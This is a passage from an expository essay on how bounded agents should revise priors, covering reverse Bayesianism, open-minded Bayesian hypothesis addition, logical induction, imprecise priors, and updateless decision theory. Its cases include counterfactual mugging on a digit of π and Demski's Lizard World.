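One can avoid this result by keeping only the ratios between the most specific possibilities, here the landlord and Bob. This is closer to Karni and Vierø's rule, but Pettigrew has a counterexample to this too. In his example, you have no information about your friend Jan's politics and give 1/3 each to her being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. If you had known this at the start, you might have given each of the four positions 1/4. Your credence that Jan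 is a liberal would then rise to 1/2, and the ratio of liberal to conservative would change from 1:1 to 2:1.

This example depends on dividing credence evenly among the categories one already has. Someone who knew from surveys that a third of people were liberals would have no reason to change that figure after learning a new word for some of them. Pettigrew needs only the weaker claim that a person without such information may reasonably start again from the longer list.

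Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson gave an example in 2021 that doesn't depend on counting categories. Your partner says she is working late, but you see her going into your best friend's house and suspect an affair. Someone then points out that the two may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. You now lower the probability of an affair relative to the probability that they are simply good friends.

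Suppose, for example, that before you saw her, your credence was 0.1 in an affair and 0.9 in a friendship. You thought an affair would lead to a secret visit like this with probability 0.27 and a friendship with probability 0.02, so seeing her took your credences to 0.6 for an affair and 0.4 for a friendship. Then you think of the party and realise that a friendship could easily lead to such a visit, so you raise 0.02 to 0.06. With the new figure, the same sighting gives 1/3 for an affair and 2/3 for a friendship. Reverse Bayesianism requires the ratio to stay at 3:2, but thinking of the party has changed how well a friendship explains what you saw.

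A defender could reply that the rule covers only pure growth in awareness, and that here you have also corrected a mistaken estimate. But the new idea exposed the mistake, so the two are hard to separate. Romanovskiy agrees that reverse Bayesianism has exceptions and suggests using it as one step in a longer procedure. The agent uses the rule to find the smallest change that makes room for the new possibility, and can then consider whether the discovery justifies a larger one.

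### Six arguments that stop agreeing

Pettigrew asks whether the existing arguments for conditioning can determine how an agent should change its credences when it becomes aware of a new possibility. He examines six arguments that all support conditioning on new evidence, and finds that they support different rules for responding to a new possibility.

Peter Brown showed in 1976 that, under the agent's prior, no plan for changing its credences has a higher expected utility than conditioning. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave a similar argument in 2006, based on the accuracy of credences rather than practical gains. Both calculations use prior probabilities for what the agent might learn. The agent has none for ideas that haven't occurred to it, so it can't calculate the expected value of a plan for responding to them. The arguments therefore permit any response, a result Pettigrew calls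 "Anything Goes".

Lewis's Dutch book argument, in the form Pettigrew uses, supports a different rule, which requires the prior to be a weighted average of the credences that the agent's plan might lead it to adopt. An accuracy argument by Pettigrew and R. A. Briggs leads to the same requirement. This rules out very little when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, because one can excuse any jump in credence by supposing an opposite jump in circumstances that never arose. Suppose you have a credence of 0.5 that Jan is on the left, and you would raise it to 0.9 on learning that there are two kinds of socialist. That seems absurd, but the rule allows it if you would lower your credence to 0.1 on learning that there are two kinds of conservative, since 0.5 is an average of 0.9 and 0.1.

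Dmitri Gallow's argument and a version of it about practical decisions both use the prior to assess new credences directly. If the agent learns no new evidence, the prior assigns the highest expected accuracy to its existing credences. So if the agent divides "liberal" into two kinds, their credences must still add up to 1/3, which Pettigrew considers too strict. If the agent discovers a possibility outside all the old ones, such as Jan's being a leftist, the prior no longer covers every case, and the argument imposes no constraint.

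Pettigrew concludes that even the strict arguments bind an agent only while its prior keeps its authority. Becoming aware of a new possibility often removes that authority, because the agent realises that it would have started with different credences had it known of the possibility. Levi similarly holds that an agent may find good reason to give up a commitment. Pettigrew goes further and denies that any norm determines when a prior should lose its authority.

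That seems to allow an agent to change its mind for no reason. Suppose it has a credence of 0.4 in rain and later switches to 0.6 without learning anything. Whether or not it rains, the two credences have a total squared error of 0.52, but a credence of 0.5 at both times would have given 0.50. Pettigrew replies that by the later time the agent can't go back and choose 0.5 twice. It can only keep 0.4, which is more accurate if it stays dry, or move to 0.6, which is more accurate if it rains. He is right about that choice, but his reply leaves him with no objection to an agent that abandons its prior for no reason.

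### Open-minded Bayesians

Wenmackers and Romeijn tried to give the agent a definite procedure for adding hypotheses. In the version that Sterkenburg and de Heide call hybrid, the agent sets aside part of its prior for hypotheses nobody has proposed yet. It ignores this reserve while it learns from evidence. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the agent gives it a share of the reserve and recalculates all its probabilities as though the hypothesis had been included from the start.

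Suppose the coin agent began with a credence of 0.45 in each of its two hypotheses, kept 0.1 in reserve, and has since seen 18 heads in 20 tosses. It now hears of the weighted coin and gives it half the reserve. These tosses are over 1,500 times more probable with the weighted coin than with a fair one, so the agent's credence in the weighted coin immediately rises to about 0.99.

If an ordinary Bayesian agent gives the true hypothesis a positive prior, then with probability 1 its predictions for the next outcome converge to the true probabilities. Sterkenburg and de Heide ask whether open-minded agents have the same guarantee once someone has proposed the true hypothesis. These agents do if only finitely many further hypotheses arrive, but the guarantee can fail if hypotheses keep arriving forever.

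Suppose the coin is fair and the agent already considers that hypothesis. After 20 tosses, somebody proposes that the coin was certain to produce exactly the series it did, that its next toss has a 0.9 chance of landing heads, and that it will behave like a fair coin from then on. The agent gives this new hypothesis a prior probability of only 0.001, taken from its reserve. But a fair coin had less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing that series, so when the agent recalculates its credences from the tosses, its credence in the new hypothesis rises above 0.999. It now predicts heads on the next toss with a probability of almost 0.9.

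The same thing can happen again after more tosses, with another hypothesis made to fit all the results so far. If the agent halves the share it gives each new hypothesis, the reserve never runs out. A slightly longer wait between proposals makes up for the smaller share, because each extra toss makes the data less probable under the existing hypotheses, while the next new hypothesis fits perfectly. In the simplest case that Sterkenburg and de Heide calculate, the wait needs to grow by only about one toss each time. The agent then makes badly wrong predictions infinitely often, although it has had the true hypothesis all along.

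Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair is to give new hypotheses no credit for fitting old data. The agent treats each new hypothesis as though it had assigned the past results the same probability that the agent did. The agent's credence in the hypothesis therefore starts at the share the agent gave it, and only successful predictions can raise it. Combined with a limited reserve, this restores the guarantee for predictions of the next outcome. They conjecture that the guarantee also holds for more distant predictions, but have not proved it.

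The repair delays the agent in accepting a new hypothesis that is good. The weighted coin would start at a probability of about 0.05 instead of 0.99, and the agent would need another 20 tosses like the first 20 to bring it to 0.99. One defence of the delay is that somebody who invents a hypothesis to fit the data has already used the data once, but this defence is weaker if the person thought of weighted coins without having seen the tosses. Sterkenburg and de Heide note that scientists normally look for new hypotheses only when the existing ones fit badly. A test for bad fit might exclude many useless proposals, though their proof doesn't cover agents that use one.

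### What the old prior still settles

Discovering a new possibility usually affects only part of a prior. Pettigrew observes that learning of a new political position gives an agent no reason to reconsider how many white rhinos are left in the wild. The agent should keep its old credences about rhinos and still update them by conditioning. Between discoveries, the Dutch book argument still supports planning to condition on any evidence the agent can describe.

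Part of an old plan can survive too. If Grant and Quiggin's conditions hold at every stage of the agent's growing awareness, it can carry out its earlier decisions and add new ones for what it has discovered. It would still judge, using its new concepts, that its earlier choices were best given what it had observed when it made them.

The open-minded coin agent's credences, however, don't all come from one prior. Before anyone mentioned weighted coins, its credence in heads on the next toss, given the 18 heads and two tails, was 0.5. After it heard of the weighted coin and recalculated from the same tosses, its credence was about 0.9. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that one can combine an open-minded agent's successive predictions into a single coherent probability function. But that function depends on which hypotheses people will propose in response to each possible series of results, so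 the agent could not have used it as a prior.

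## Keeping an approximate, early or imprecise prior instead

Someone who accepts that a bounded agent can't have a complete and coherent prior might still want it to keep something close to one. The agent could adopt the definition of an ideal prior and approximate it, or stop approximating early and keep the result. It could also keep a set of priors instead of one, or try to discover which prior is really its own and keep that.

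### A prior that exists only as a definition

An agent can define a prior that it can't calculate. For example, Demski's process of building a theory from random sentences defines a probability for every sentence of arithmetic, but a program can only approximate these probabilities. The agent could commit permanently to the definition and use its best current estimate whenever it needs a probability.

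The numbers the agent acts on then change, even though the definition of the prior stays fixed. Suppose that after an hour of calculation the agent puts the prior probability of some sentence at 0.2, and sells a bookie a ticket for $0.20 that pays $1 if the sentence is true. After another day of calculation its estimate is 0.6, and it buys the ticket back for $0.60. It has lost $0.40 whether or not the sentence is true, even though it observed nothing between the two trades. A bookie who has already done the longer calculation knows which way the estimate will move, so he can plan both trades in advance.

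Plans can change in the same way. In the $10 version of counterfactual mugging, paying is better than refusing if the prior probability of the rewarding case is above 1/11. If the estimate of that probability falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the recommendation changes from paying to refusing.

The definition still lets the agent regard the move from 0.2 to 0.6 as correcting an error rather than changing its standards. But the agent has to act before the corrections are complete, and the definition does not determine how it should act in the meantime.

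A further obstacle, described in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), is that an agent within the world it reasons about is smaller than that world, so it can't store an accurate and detailed model of even one way the whole world might be. A prior over complete possible worlds would assign probabilities to hypotheses that the agent could never write down.

### Degrees of incoherence

An agent that works with approximations will usually be incoherent, but perhaps only slightly. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane measure incoherence by the loss a bookie can force on the agent, relative to the size of the bets. In the first section's Dutch book, the agent lost $5 on two $100 tickets, or 2.5% of the total stakes. With credences of 0.9 in a proposition and 0.8 in its negation, it would have lost $70, or 35%.

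In a 2012 paper on mathematical uncertainty, the three applied this idea to thinkers who are not logically omniscient. Coherence remains the ideal, and a thinker who falls short of it can sometimes use ordinary statistical learning to get closer. Suppose an agent knows that a curved shape fills either 70% or 80% of a square but has not calculated which, so it gives each answer a credence of 0.5. It then picks 100 random points in the square and finds that 80 lie inside the shape. Conditioning on this result raises its credence in the 80% answer to about 0.93.

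If 80% is correct, a bookie who has done the calculation could buy a $1 ticket on that answer for $0.50 before the experiment and be sure of gaining $0.50. After the experiment, he would have to pay $0.93 and could gain only $0.07.

This works because the agent knows how probable each result would be under each answer. In much mathematical thinking, an agent doesn't know these probabilities. For example, an agent that proves a useful lemma may have no idea how likely it was to find that proof if the theorem it hopes to reach is false.

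The agent also cannot always calculate how incoherent it is. For example, an agent with a credence of 0.1 in a claim about a distant digit of π would have to work out the digit to know how much it could lose to a bookie.

A low degree of incoherence doesn't guarantee a definite plan either. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.10 in the rewarding case of the mugging and 0.92 in the other case. A bookie can guarantee himself only 1% of the stakes. But paying is worth $1 if the agent relies on the first credence and −$1.20 if it relies on the second. To decide whether to pay, the agent must change at least one of its starting credences, and the degree of incoherence doesn't determine which.

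### The market behind a logical inductor

Logical induction is a more general account of how credences about mathematics should improve with thought. Garrabrant and colleagues treat these credences as prices in a market. Each sentence has a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and a credence of 0.5 means that anyone can buy or sell the ticket that day for $0.50. A slow program proves theorems one after another, and the aim is to set sensible prices before the proofs arrive.

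The traders in this market are computer programs that read the prices each day and place orders. They must be efficient, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. One trader might buy tickets on both a sentence and its negation whenever the two together cost less than $1. Another might bet that a certain program's next output will be even if all its outputs so far have been even.

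A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum. Its possible profits and losses on a given day come from valuing its tickets under each assignment of truth values that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. A logical inductor is an algorithm whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

Suppose the program in the example always produces even numbers, but infinitely many of the tickets that bet on an output being even cost $0.90 or less. A trader could buy one such ticket, wait for the proof, make a profit of at least $0.10 and repeat this forever. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its prices for these tickets must approach $1, often long before anyone could run the program far enough to check. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the inductor's price for "the nth digit is a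 7" must approach $0.10 for distant digits.

The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues propose simulates more and more traders, each with a limited budget. Every day it finds prices at which their combined orders could earn no more than a tiny amount. This is always possible because each trader's orders must vary continuously with the price.

The prices obey the laws of probability only in the limit. On any given day they may be badly wrong, because the criterion rules out unlimited profits but allows limited ones. One could replace the first million days of prices with arbitrary numbers between $0 and $1, and the whole sequence would still satisfy the criterion, since traders can make only a finite amount from those days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is impractical and that their bounds on its speed of convergence are poor. The algorithm is also not a method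 for making decisions.

### Mugging on a digit of π

An agent could run a logical inductor for a while, stop, and keep that day's prices as its prior. *Coherent Care* raises the question of which mathematical truths a prior should contain, and one answer would be whatever the inductor had learned by then. But the agent must decide when to stop.

A version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a mathematical fact shows the difficulty. Omega chooses a distant digit of π. If the digit is odd, Omega asks the agent for $10. If the digit is even, Omega gives the agent $100, provided Omega predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. They play only once, the digit is odd, and Omega asks for the money.

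If the agent's prior gives a probability of c to the digit being even, paying has an ex ante value of 110c − 10 dollars. The value depends on the stage the agent has kept:

| Stage kept as the prior | Possible credence in "even" | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Very early | 0.02 | −$7.80 |
| Familiar with digits of π, but not with this one | 0.50 | +$45 |
| After the inductor has learned the digit | 0.001 | −$9.89 |

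The credence in the first row could just as well have been 0.98. Demski and colleagues note that an inductor's early beliefs make a terrible prior because they can be almost anything. An agent that keeps them may be wrong about far simpler matters than π. For example, if its credence that 7 × 8 = 54 is 0.5, it would give $10 to an Omega that claims it would have paid the agent $100 if 7 × 8 were 54.

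A prior taken from a late stage reflects more mathematics, but if it already includes the digit, the agent refuses for the same reason as an agent that conditions on how a coin landed. No single stopping day suits every version of the puzzle, because some digits take much longer to calculate than others. A prior early enough to leave the thousandth digit uncertain may also lack a great deal of other mathematics, while a more sophisticated one may already include that digit but not the billionth. If the agent picks a stage after hearing the puzzle, it needs a standard for picking, which the prior was supposed to supply.

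Even people who would pay in the original mugging may doubt that the agent should pay here. The argument for paying is that the agent is as uncertain about an uncalculated digit as it is about an untossed coin. If it had heard the rules before anyone worked out the digit, it would have valued a commitment to pay at $45. The argument against paying is that the digit could not have been even, so the agent would be giving up $10 for the sake of an impossible situation, whereas in the original mugging the coin could have landed the other way.

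An ideal coherent prior favours refusing to pay, since it gives "odd" a credence of 1 from the start. Anyone who thinks the agent should pay therefore needs a prior that leaves out some mathematical truths, and an account of how to reason about what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true. Demski and Garrabrant observe that most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning don't cover such cases. They list "logical updatelessness", the problem of combining updateless choice with uncertainty about mathematics, among the field's open problems.

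### Treating later thoughts as observations

A bad early stage would matter less if the agent's policy could use its later calculations. An updateless agent can plan to act on what it sees, and in principle it could also plan to act on what it works out. Demski and colleagues want an agent to follow its mathematical discoveries unless it has a good reason not to. But to plan for discoveries, the agent needs a list of those it might make and a prior probability for each.

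One proposal is to treat the agent's entire list of prices on a later day as an observation. But on any day, a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences. A sentence that states all of tomorrow's prices is much longer than any sentence priced today, so today's market has no price for it.

In unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe, Sam Eisenstat adds probabilities for these very long sentences. He requires today's price for any sentence to equal the probability-weighted average of its possible prices tomorrow. Suppose a ticket costs $0.50 today and will cost either $0.80 or $0.20 tomorrow. Each of the two price lists must then have a probability of 0.5. If the price rises to $0.80, the agent can treat the change as conditioning on learning that tomorrow's list is the higher one.

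But an agent can also meet Eisenstat's requirement by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. It would then have given zero probability to any price change that occurred. Demski and colleagues take this as a sign that the construction is incomplete.

The agent also needs sensible beliefs about what its actions would lead to, even when the sentences describing them are very long. Soto has suggested that if an agent believes something is true of every number, it should believe it just as strongly of each particular number, however long that number's description is. Demski and colleagues conjecture that constraints like this would make updateless choice workable for an agent with limited computation. They say that an earlier version, which Soto and Demski built on logical induction, was not very good.

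### Self-trust without omniscience

The earlier theorems about self-modification assume that the agent values "whatever action turns out to be best" at least as highly as it would if it knew which action that was. An agent with limited computation may well get this value wrong. Logical inductors learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones, but an agent also needs to trust the choices it will make using those beliefs.

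Researchers have made several attempts to prove something about such choices. *Seeking Collaborators*, an outline of Demski's research plans, mentions a "limited" result for a decision theory based on logical induction. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* gives an argument that fails if the agent sometimes experiments with actions it doesn't think best. The argument also needs well-defined expectations for every action, and experimenting is one of the usual ways to provide them, because an agent that is certain it won't take an action can't condition on taking it.

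*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is a more ambitious attempt, published as an unsigned note on a personal website. The site's owner, Ed, is a doctoral student in mathematics who lists a paper on "cyclic ablation" among his projects. He is probably Eduard Kapelko, whose *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) presents a method of that name for editing language models. The note dates from September 2025 or later, since it cites a manuscript from that month. It has no listed journal or conference, so its proofs are best treated as unreviewed.

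The note allows the agent to undervalue its later choice by some amount, ε. It follows the original proof step by step and finds that this error doesn't grow, so if the other assumptions hold exactly, self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε.

To show that the error shrinks with experience, the note borrows a model of bounded agents by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer. In this model, an agent faces decisions repeatedly and tests hypotheses that each recommend an action and promise a reward. Under the note's assumptions, the agent's average error approaches zero, but large errors can continue forever if they become rare enough. If the agent made a $10 error only in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, its average error after 1,000 rounds would be four cents. It could still want to modify itself in each of those rounds.

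One version of the result also assumes that the agent's responses to different observations are probabilistically independent. An example in the note shows what can go wrong otherwise. An agent has two possible responses to one observation, and their values depend on how it responds to another:

| Response | If the other response is good | If the other response is bad |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
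| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better in both columns. But if the agent believes that A would go with the bad response and B with the good one, it expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B, so it chooses B.

The note describes two approaches that don't require independence. The agent can choose the best policy among those that pass a test it can apply to its own estimates, though this may exclude the best policy overall. Or it can commit to trying every combination of responses infinitely often, but less and less frequently. This second approach leads to the best average result if rewards are stable and the agent can repeat its decisions indefinitely. According to the note, it doesn't help an agent that decides only once, as in the mugging on π.

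Even if the proofs are correct, they don't support keeping an early prior. The agent in the note keeps improving its estimates and makes each decision using those for the current round. It achieves self-trust by learning what its policies are worth, and an agent that kept its first day's estimates would have no guarantee of self-trust. Demski's own work has moved in a similar direction. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, he has put less emphasis on perfecting decision theory and now studies when one logical inductor should trust another, using agents that do update.

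### A set of priors

An agent that can't justify an exact probability could keep a range by adopting an imprecise prior, which is a set of probability functions. Levi recommends moving to such a set when one begins to doubt a precise commitment, but an agent could also use one permanently. The agent would not have to fill gaps in its credences arbitrarily, because it could keep every coherent function that agrees with the credences it already has.

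Suppose that in the mugging with a coin, the functions in the agent's set give the rewarding case probabilities from 0.05 to 0.5. Paying is then worth anything from −$4.50 to +$45, while refusing is worth nothing. Some functions favour paying and others favour refusing, so the set alone doesn't rank the two policies. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing in such cases:

| Rule | Which policies it allows | Result in the mugging |
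|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Any policy, unless another is better under every function | Either |
| E-admissibility | Any policy that is best under at least one function | Either |
| Maximin | The policy with the highest value in the worst case | Refuse |
| Minimax regret | The policy that can fall least far short of the best one | Pay |
| Averaging | The policy with the highest weighted average value | Pay, if both ends of the range count equally |

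The two permissive rules can disagree when there are more than two options. Suppose an agent's set contains two functions, one with a 0.9 chance of rain and the other with a 0.1 chance. It can bet $10 on rain at even odds, bet $10 against rain at even odds, or accept a gift of $1. Each bet is worth $8 under one function and −$8 under the other. The gift is not the best option under either function, so E-admissibility forbids it. Maximality allows it, because neither bet is better than the gift under both functions. If the set also included a function with a 0.5 chance of rain, the gift would be best under that function and both rules would allow it.

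Permissive rules can also let an agent pass up a certain gain. In an example Adam Elga described in 2010, one bet loses $10 if a proposition is true and wins $15 if it is false, and another wins $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But an agent whose credences in the proposition range from 0.1 to 0.8 may refuse either bet when it considers them separately, so it may refuse both. An agent that knows both offers are coming and chooses a whole plan in advance would not refuse both, since taking both is better under every probability function in its set.

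Maximin always gives a recommendation, but that recommendation depends on the most pessimistic function in the agent's set. The agent refuses to pay in the mugging even if paying is better under nearly all the functions. It can also abandon a good plan when it learns something. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and, independently, a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. A ticket costs $0.40 and pays $1 if the two coins match. Before the tosses, the chance of a match is 0.5 whatever the second coin's bias, so a plan to buy the ticket has an expected profit of $0.10 under every function.

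The agent then sees how the fair coin landed. Whether it landed heads or tails, the chance of a match is now the chance that the second coin lands the same way. That chance could be as low as 0.1, which makes the ticket worth −$0.30 in the worst case. An agent that conditions every function and then applies maximin will refuse the ticket, and it can predict this before the toss. An agent that keeps its original set and chooses a whole plan will buy the ticket. Here an imprecise prior gives the agent another reason to choose ex ante.

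An agent using minimax regret pays in the mugging, because paying can fall short of refusing by at most $4.50, while refusing can fall short of paying by $45. But adding an option that the agent doesn't take can make it refuse. Suppose it could also make a bet that wins $60 in the unrewarding case and loses $80 in the rewarding one. The largest possible regret is now $57.50 for paying, $55 for the bet and $53 for refusing, so the agent refuses.

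Averaging avoids these problems by giving each function a weight. If both ends of the range get equal weight, paying is worth $20.25. But the weighted average of several probability functions is itself a probability function, so the agent has a precise prior after all and must justify the weights.

The limits of the range also need justification, and an agent that doubts whether it can justify a single probability may find it no easier to justify two limits. The choice of limits can change the recommendation. If the lowest probability of the rewarding case were 0.10 instead of 0.05, paying would be better under every function, and all the rules would recommend it.

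An imprecise prior also fails to represent uncertainty about mathematics if every function in the set is coherent. All of them assign probability 1 to the correct parity of the digit of π, so the agent has no range of credences about it. No program can calculate even one such function for ordinary arithmetic, as proved earlier. The set could include incoherent functions, but these may not give a definite ranking of policies, and then a rule such as maximality has nothing to compare. The functions also omit any possibility that the agent has never considered.

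### Finding out which prior is one's own

Perhaps the agent already has a prior but doesn't know what it is. It could then promise to keep that prior once it discovers it. Demski considers this idea in an imaginary conversation with a defender of updateless choice. They suppose that people have worked out exactly what they value and want to build an AI system that chooses its policy by a fixed prior. The defender thinks the system should use our own prior, because a much broader one could lead it to sacrifice our interests for the sake of worlds we don't believe in, and one that incorporated too much information might lead it to reject bargains we would endorse.

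Demski points out that we don't know exactly what our prior is. The defender suggests that the system could estimate it by studying people. Suppose we have narrowed the possibilities to two priors, P1 and P2, and the system can later find out which is ours. If P2 is bad enough, a system that gave them equal weight might do something catastrophic by the standards of P1. For example, a plan might have an expected utility of −1,000 under P1 and +3,000 under P2. The average is +1,000, so a system that always judged by the average would carry out the plan even after discovering that P1 was ours.

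The defender agrees that the system should update on which prior is correct. Demski replies that people are in the same position, because we are still learning which prior to use. If we should update on what we learn, we should not simply follow updateless decision theory with whatever prior we have now.

A reader objected that an ordinary updateless agent can handle this kind of uncertainty. Suppose opening one envelope gains $100 and opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation will reveal which is which. Opening one at random has an expected value of −$4,950, so an agent without time for the calculation leaves both alone. An agent with enough time does the calculation and opens the right one. Its prior already favours that policy, so it does not need to revise the prior.

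Demski accepts that this works when each hypothesis concerns only the world in which it is true. In his example, an AI system gives equal credence to two hypotheses about what is valuable. Under the first, a world full of rainbows is worth 100 and puppies are worth nothing, while under the second, a world full of puppies is worth 90 and rainbows are worth nothing. The system will find out which hypothesis is true. Demski then supposes that each hypothesis also assigns value to what the system would have done if the other had been true.

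| Policy | Value if only the actual world counts | Value if both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Make what is valuable in the actual world | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make the wrong thing | 0 | 95 |

If only the actual world counts, the system should act on what it discovers. If both worlds count, it should make rainbows even after learning that only puppies are valuable. Demski argues that uncertainty about the correct prior can have the same effect. A broad prior may contain many hypotheses that depend on what the agent does in other worlds, and he thinks it would be hard to exclude them all in advance. So the envelope example shows only that an updateless agent can sometimes learn which prior to use.

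The defender also argues that an agent has to trust its own prior, because by that prior no other credences have a higher expected value. Demski answers that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write out in full. Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.1 that a certain digit of π is a 7, and she knows that Bob has calculated the digit. By her own credences, her estimate has an expected squared error of 0.09 and Bob's has an expected squared error of zero, so she can prefer Bob's credence to hers without knowing what it is.

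The defender replies that Alice can condition on Bob's credence when he tells her, which is right for a single digit. But to learn from Bob's entire prior, she would need a probability for every form it might take, and if his prior is as large as hers, it might not fit inside her own. Eisenstat's construction faces the same size problem when it treats a later list of prices as an observation.

An agent may also never be sure that it has found its prior. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, argue that we are imperfectly reliable at identifying our own credences. They think a decision theory can still give guidance based on facts that the agent can't access. If so, "use your own prior" could be correct advice for someone who doesn't know what her prior is. But an agent that compares policies by calculating their expected utility has to use its current estimate of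 its prior.

Demski suspects that the real uncertainty is about which prior we endorse, not just which one we have. Suppose a woman discovers that her prior gave a high probability to bad luck on Fridays, for no reason she can now defend. If she keeps that prior because it is hers, she will plan around a superstition she no longer accepts, but dropping the superstition means revising her prior by some standard other than its being hers.

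## What happens when a faulty prior is kept

An agent can recover from many faults in its prior without revising it. Suppose the superstitious woman gives a credence of 0.9 to the hypothesis that half of all Fridays bring a mishap, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that only a tenth do. She then has mishaps on two of the next 20 Fridays. If she conditions on this, her credence in the first hypothesis falls to about 0.006 and she stops taking precautions. An updateless agent with the same prior would stop too, since it would have planned from the start to drop the precautions if most Fridays went well.

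The two agents behave differently when a world they have ruled out would reward or punish what they do in this one. After an observation o, an agent that conditions first gives each action a the value

sum over worlds w of P(w given o) × utility of a in w

An updateless agent, with the rest of its policy held fixed, uses

sum over worlds w of P(w) × utility in w of being disposed to do a after o

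A world where o can't occur has zero weight in the first sum but keeps its prior weight in the second. If the agent's response to o affects what happens in that world, an error in the world's prior weight has its full effect on the agent's choice, and evidence that the agent is in a different world does not reduce that effect.

### A mugger who keeps coming back

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega returns every week. Omega has tossed one fair coin, the agent has lost, and Omega asks it for $100. The agent pays because Omega would have given it $10,000 had it won. A week later Omega makes the same request about the same toss. On the third visit the agent asks how long this will go on, and Omega says forever. Had the agent won the toss, Omega would have simulated it losing and given it $10,000 for every week in which the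 simulated agent paid.

Under the prior, each weekly payment is worth $4,950, as in Nesov's single mugging. Demski assumes that every dollar counts equally, except that later money is discounted to keep the endless total finite. Paying in only some weeks is therefore better than never paying but worse than always paying. After two years the agent has paid $10,400, knowing all along that it would get nothing back, and it continues to pay every week.

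Demski expects many readers to be comfortable with the first few payments but to feel foolish by the hundredth. For readers who still don't feel foolish, he suggests replacing the coin with a digit of π, the same one every week. One reader said he would keep paying in the coin version but leaned towards never paying in the digit version, because a universe where the digit was different might contradict other things he had observed. Another saw no difference between weekly visits and a single mugging with a recurring payment. Demski admitted that the story seemed to convince only people who already shared his intuition.

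Repetition adds no new principle, but it shows how the losses from a faulty prior could accumulate. The coin in this story was fair, so the agent's prior wasn't faulty. Suppose instead that the agent started with a credence of 0.5 in the winning side when, given what it knew at the time, it should have started with 0.005. By the better prior, each payment is worth 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100, or −$49.50. The updateless agent still pays every week for as long as it lives. An agent that made the same mistake but conditions on the toss never pays Omega.

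### Lizard World

Demski also asks how an agent would come to have the right prior for a puzzle like this. A realistic agent would have existed for some time and gathered good evidence that it was now facing Omega. People who tell these stories often add that Omega has a long record of accurate predictions. That may be enough for an agent that conditions on its evidence before it chooses. An updateless agent also needs a prior in which nothing else outweighs Omega's offer, which Demski considers a large assumption.

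His example is Lizard World, where the agent might have found itself instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy matches an updating agent's in everything except the response to their offer. They need this exception because only an updateless agent would change its behaviour on Earth to please lizards somewhere else.

Demski gives Lizard World a prior probability of one half, but a much smaller probability can be enough. Suppose the probability is 0.001, the lizards' reward is worth $100,000, and a policy of paying Omega is worth $45 on Earth, as in the $10 mugging.

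| Policy on Earth | Earth (0.999) | Lizard World (0.001) | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Omega | +$45 | $0 | +$44.96 |
| Refuse | $0 | +$100,000 | +$100 |

The agent refuses. With these rewards, it would refuse whenever the prior probability of Lizard World was above about 1 in 2,200. It can see that it is on Earth and become certain that it will never meet a lizard, but its calculation still uses the prior of 0.001.

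The lizards could reward any behaviour, such as throwing banknotes into the sea, so the faulty prior is a problem even for someone who thinks that refusing Omega is right. With the same figures, the updateless agent would give up anything worth less than about $100 on Earth to satisfy the lizards.

A broad prior makes such cases hard to avoid. The coin agent could discover the weighted coin if it began with a credence of 0.001 in it, and an agent needs many small credences like that to learn about an unfamiliar world. Demski worries that a prior this broad, such as Solomonoff's, will also give some weight to worlds where somebody rewards strange conduct on Earth. An agent that conditions on its evidence can discard those worlds once it sees that it isn't in them, but an updateless agent can't. A broad prior should help the updateless agent learn, but it also gives the agent more reasons to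 ignore what it has learned.

Demski argues that a reason supplied by the prior is good only if the prior described the world well. This answers an imagined defender who says that an updateless agent departs from what is best on Earth only for a good reason, in this case a chance of the lizards' reward. In the original mugging, the puzzle guarantees that the coin is fair, but nothing comparable supports the figure of 0.001 for Lizard World.

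Dai acknowledges a related puzzle in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*. If an agent cares only about the real world and is sure there is only one, it seems odd that its earlier self should sometimes want to overrule its later self, who knows more about which world is real. Anthony DiGiovanni replied that the later self's knowledge also gives it different incentives. This explains why the two selves conflict, but it doesn't justify letting the earlier self overrule the later one when the earlier self's opinions were badly mistaken.

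### Does a bad prior harm every Bayesian?

In the discussion of Demski's essay, Wei Dai asked whether the problem was unique to updateless agents. An ordinary Bayesian might start with a high credence in a god who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples. That agent would avoid apples all its life. Dai suggested that a reasonable prior would give such gods a low probability, and that this would solve the problem for both kinds of agent.

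Demski agreed that the point was important but thought updateless agents had it significantly worse. An agent that conditions has several protections against a bad hypothesis:

- The hypothesis assigns probabilities to observations, so evidence can count against it.
- If the prior favours simple hypotheses, it may penalise one that needs a complicated story to explain why the evidence never counts against it.
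- People who train the agent can correct its estimates of value directly.

None of these necessarily helps with Lizard World, because the updateless agent uses only the prior probability it assigned to that world. Evidence and corrections that arrive on Earth don't change that probability.

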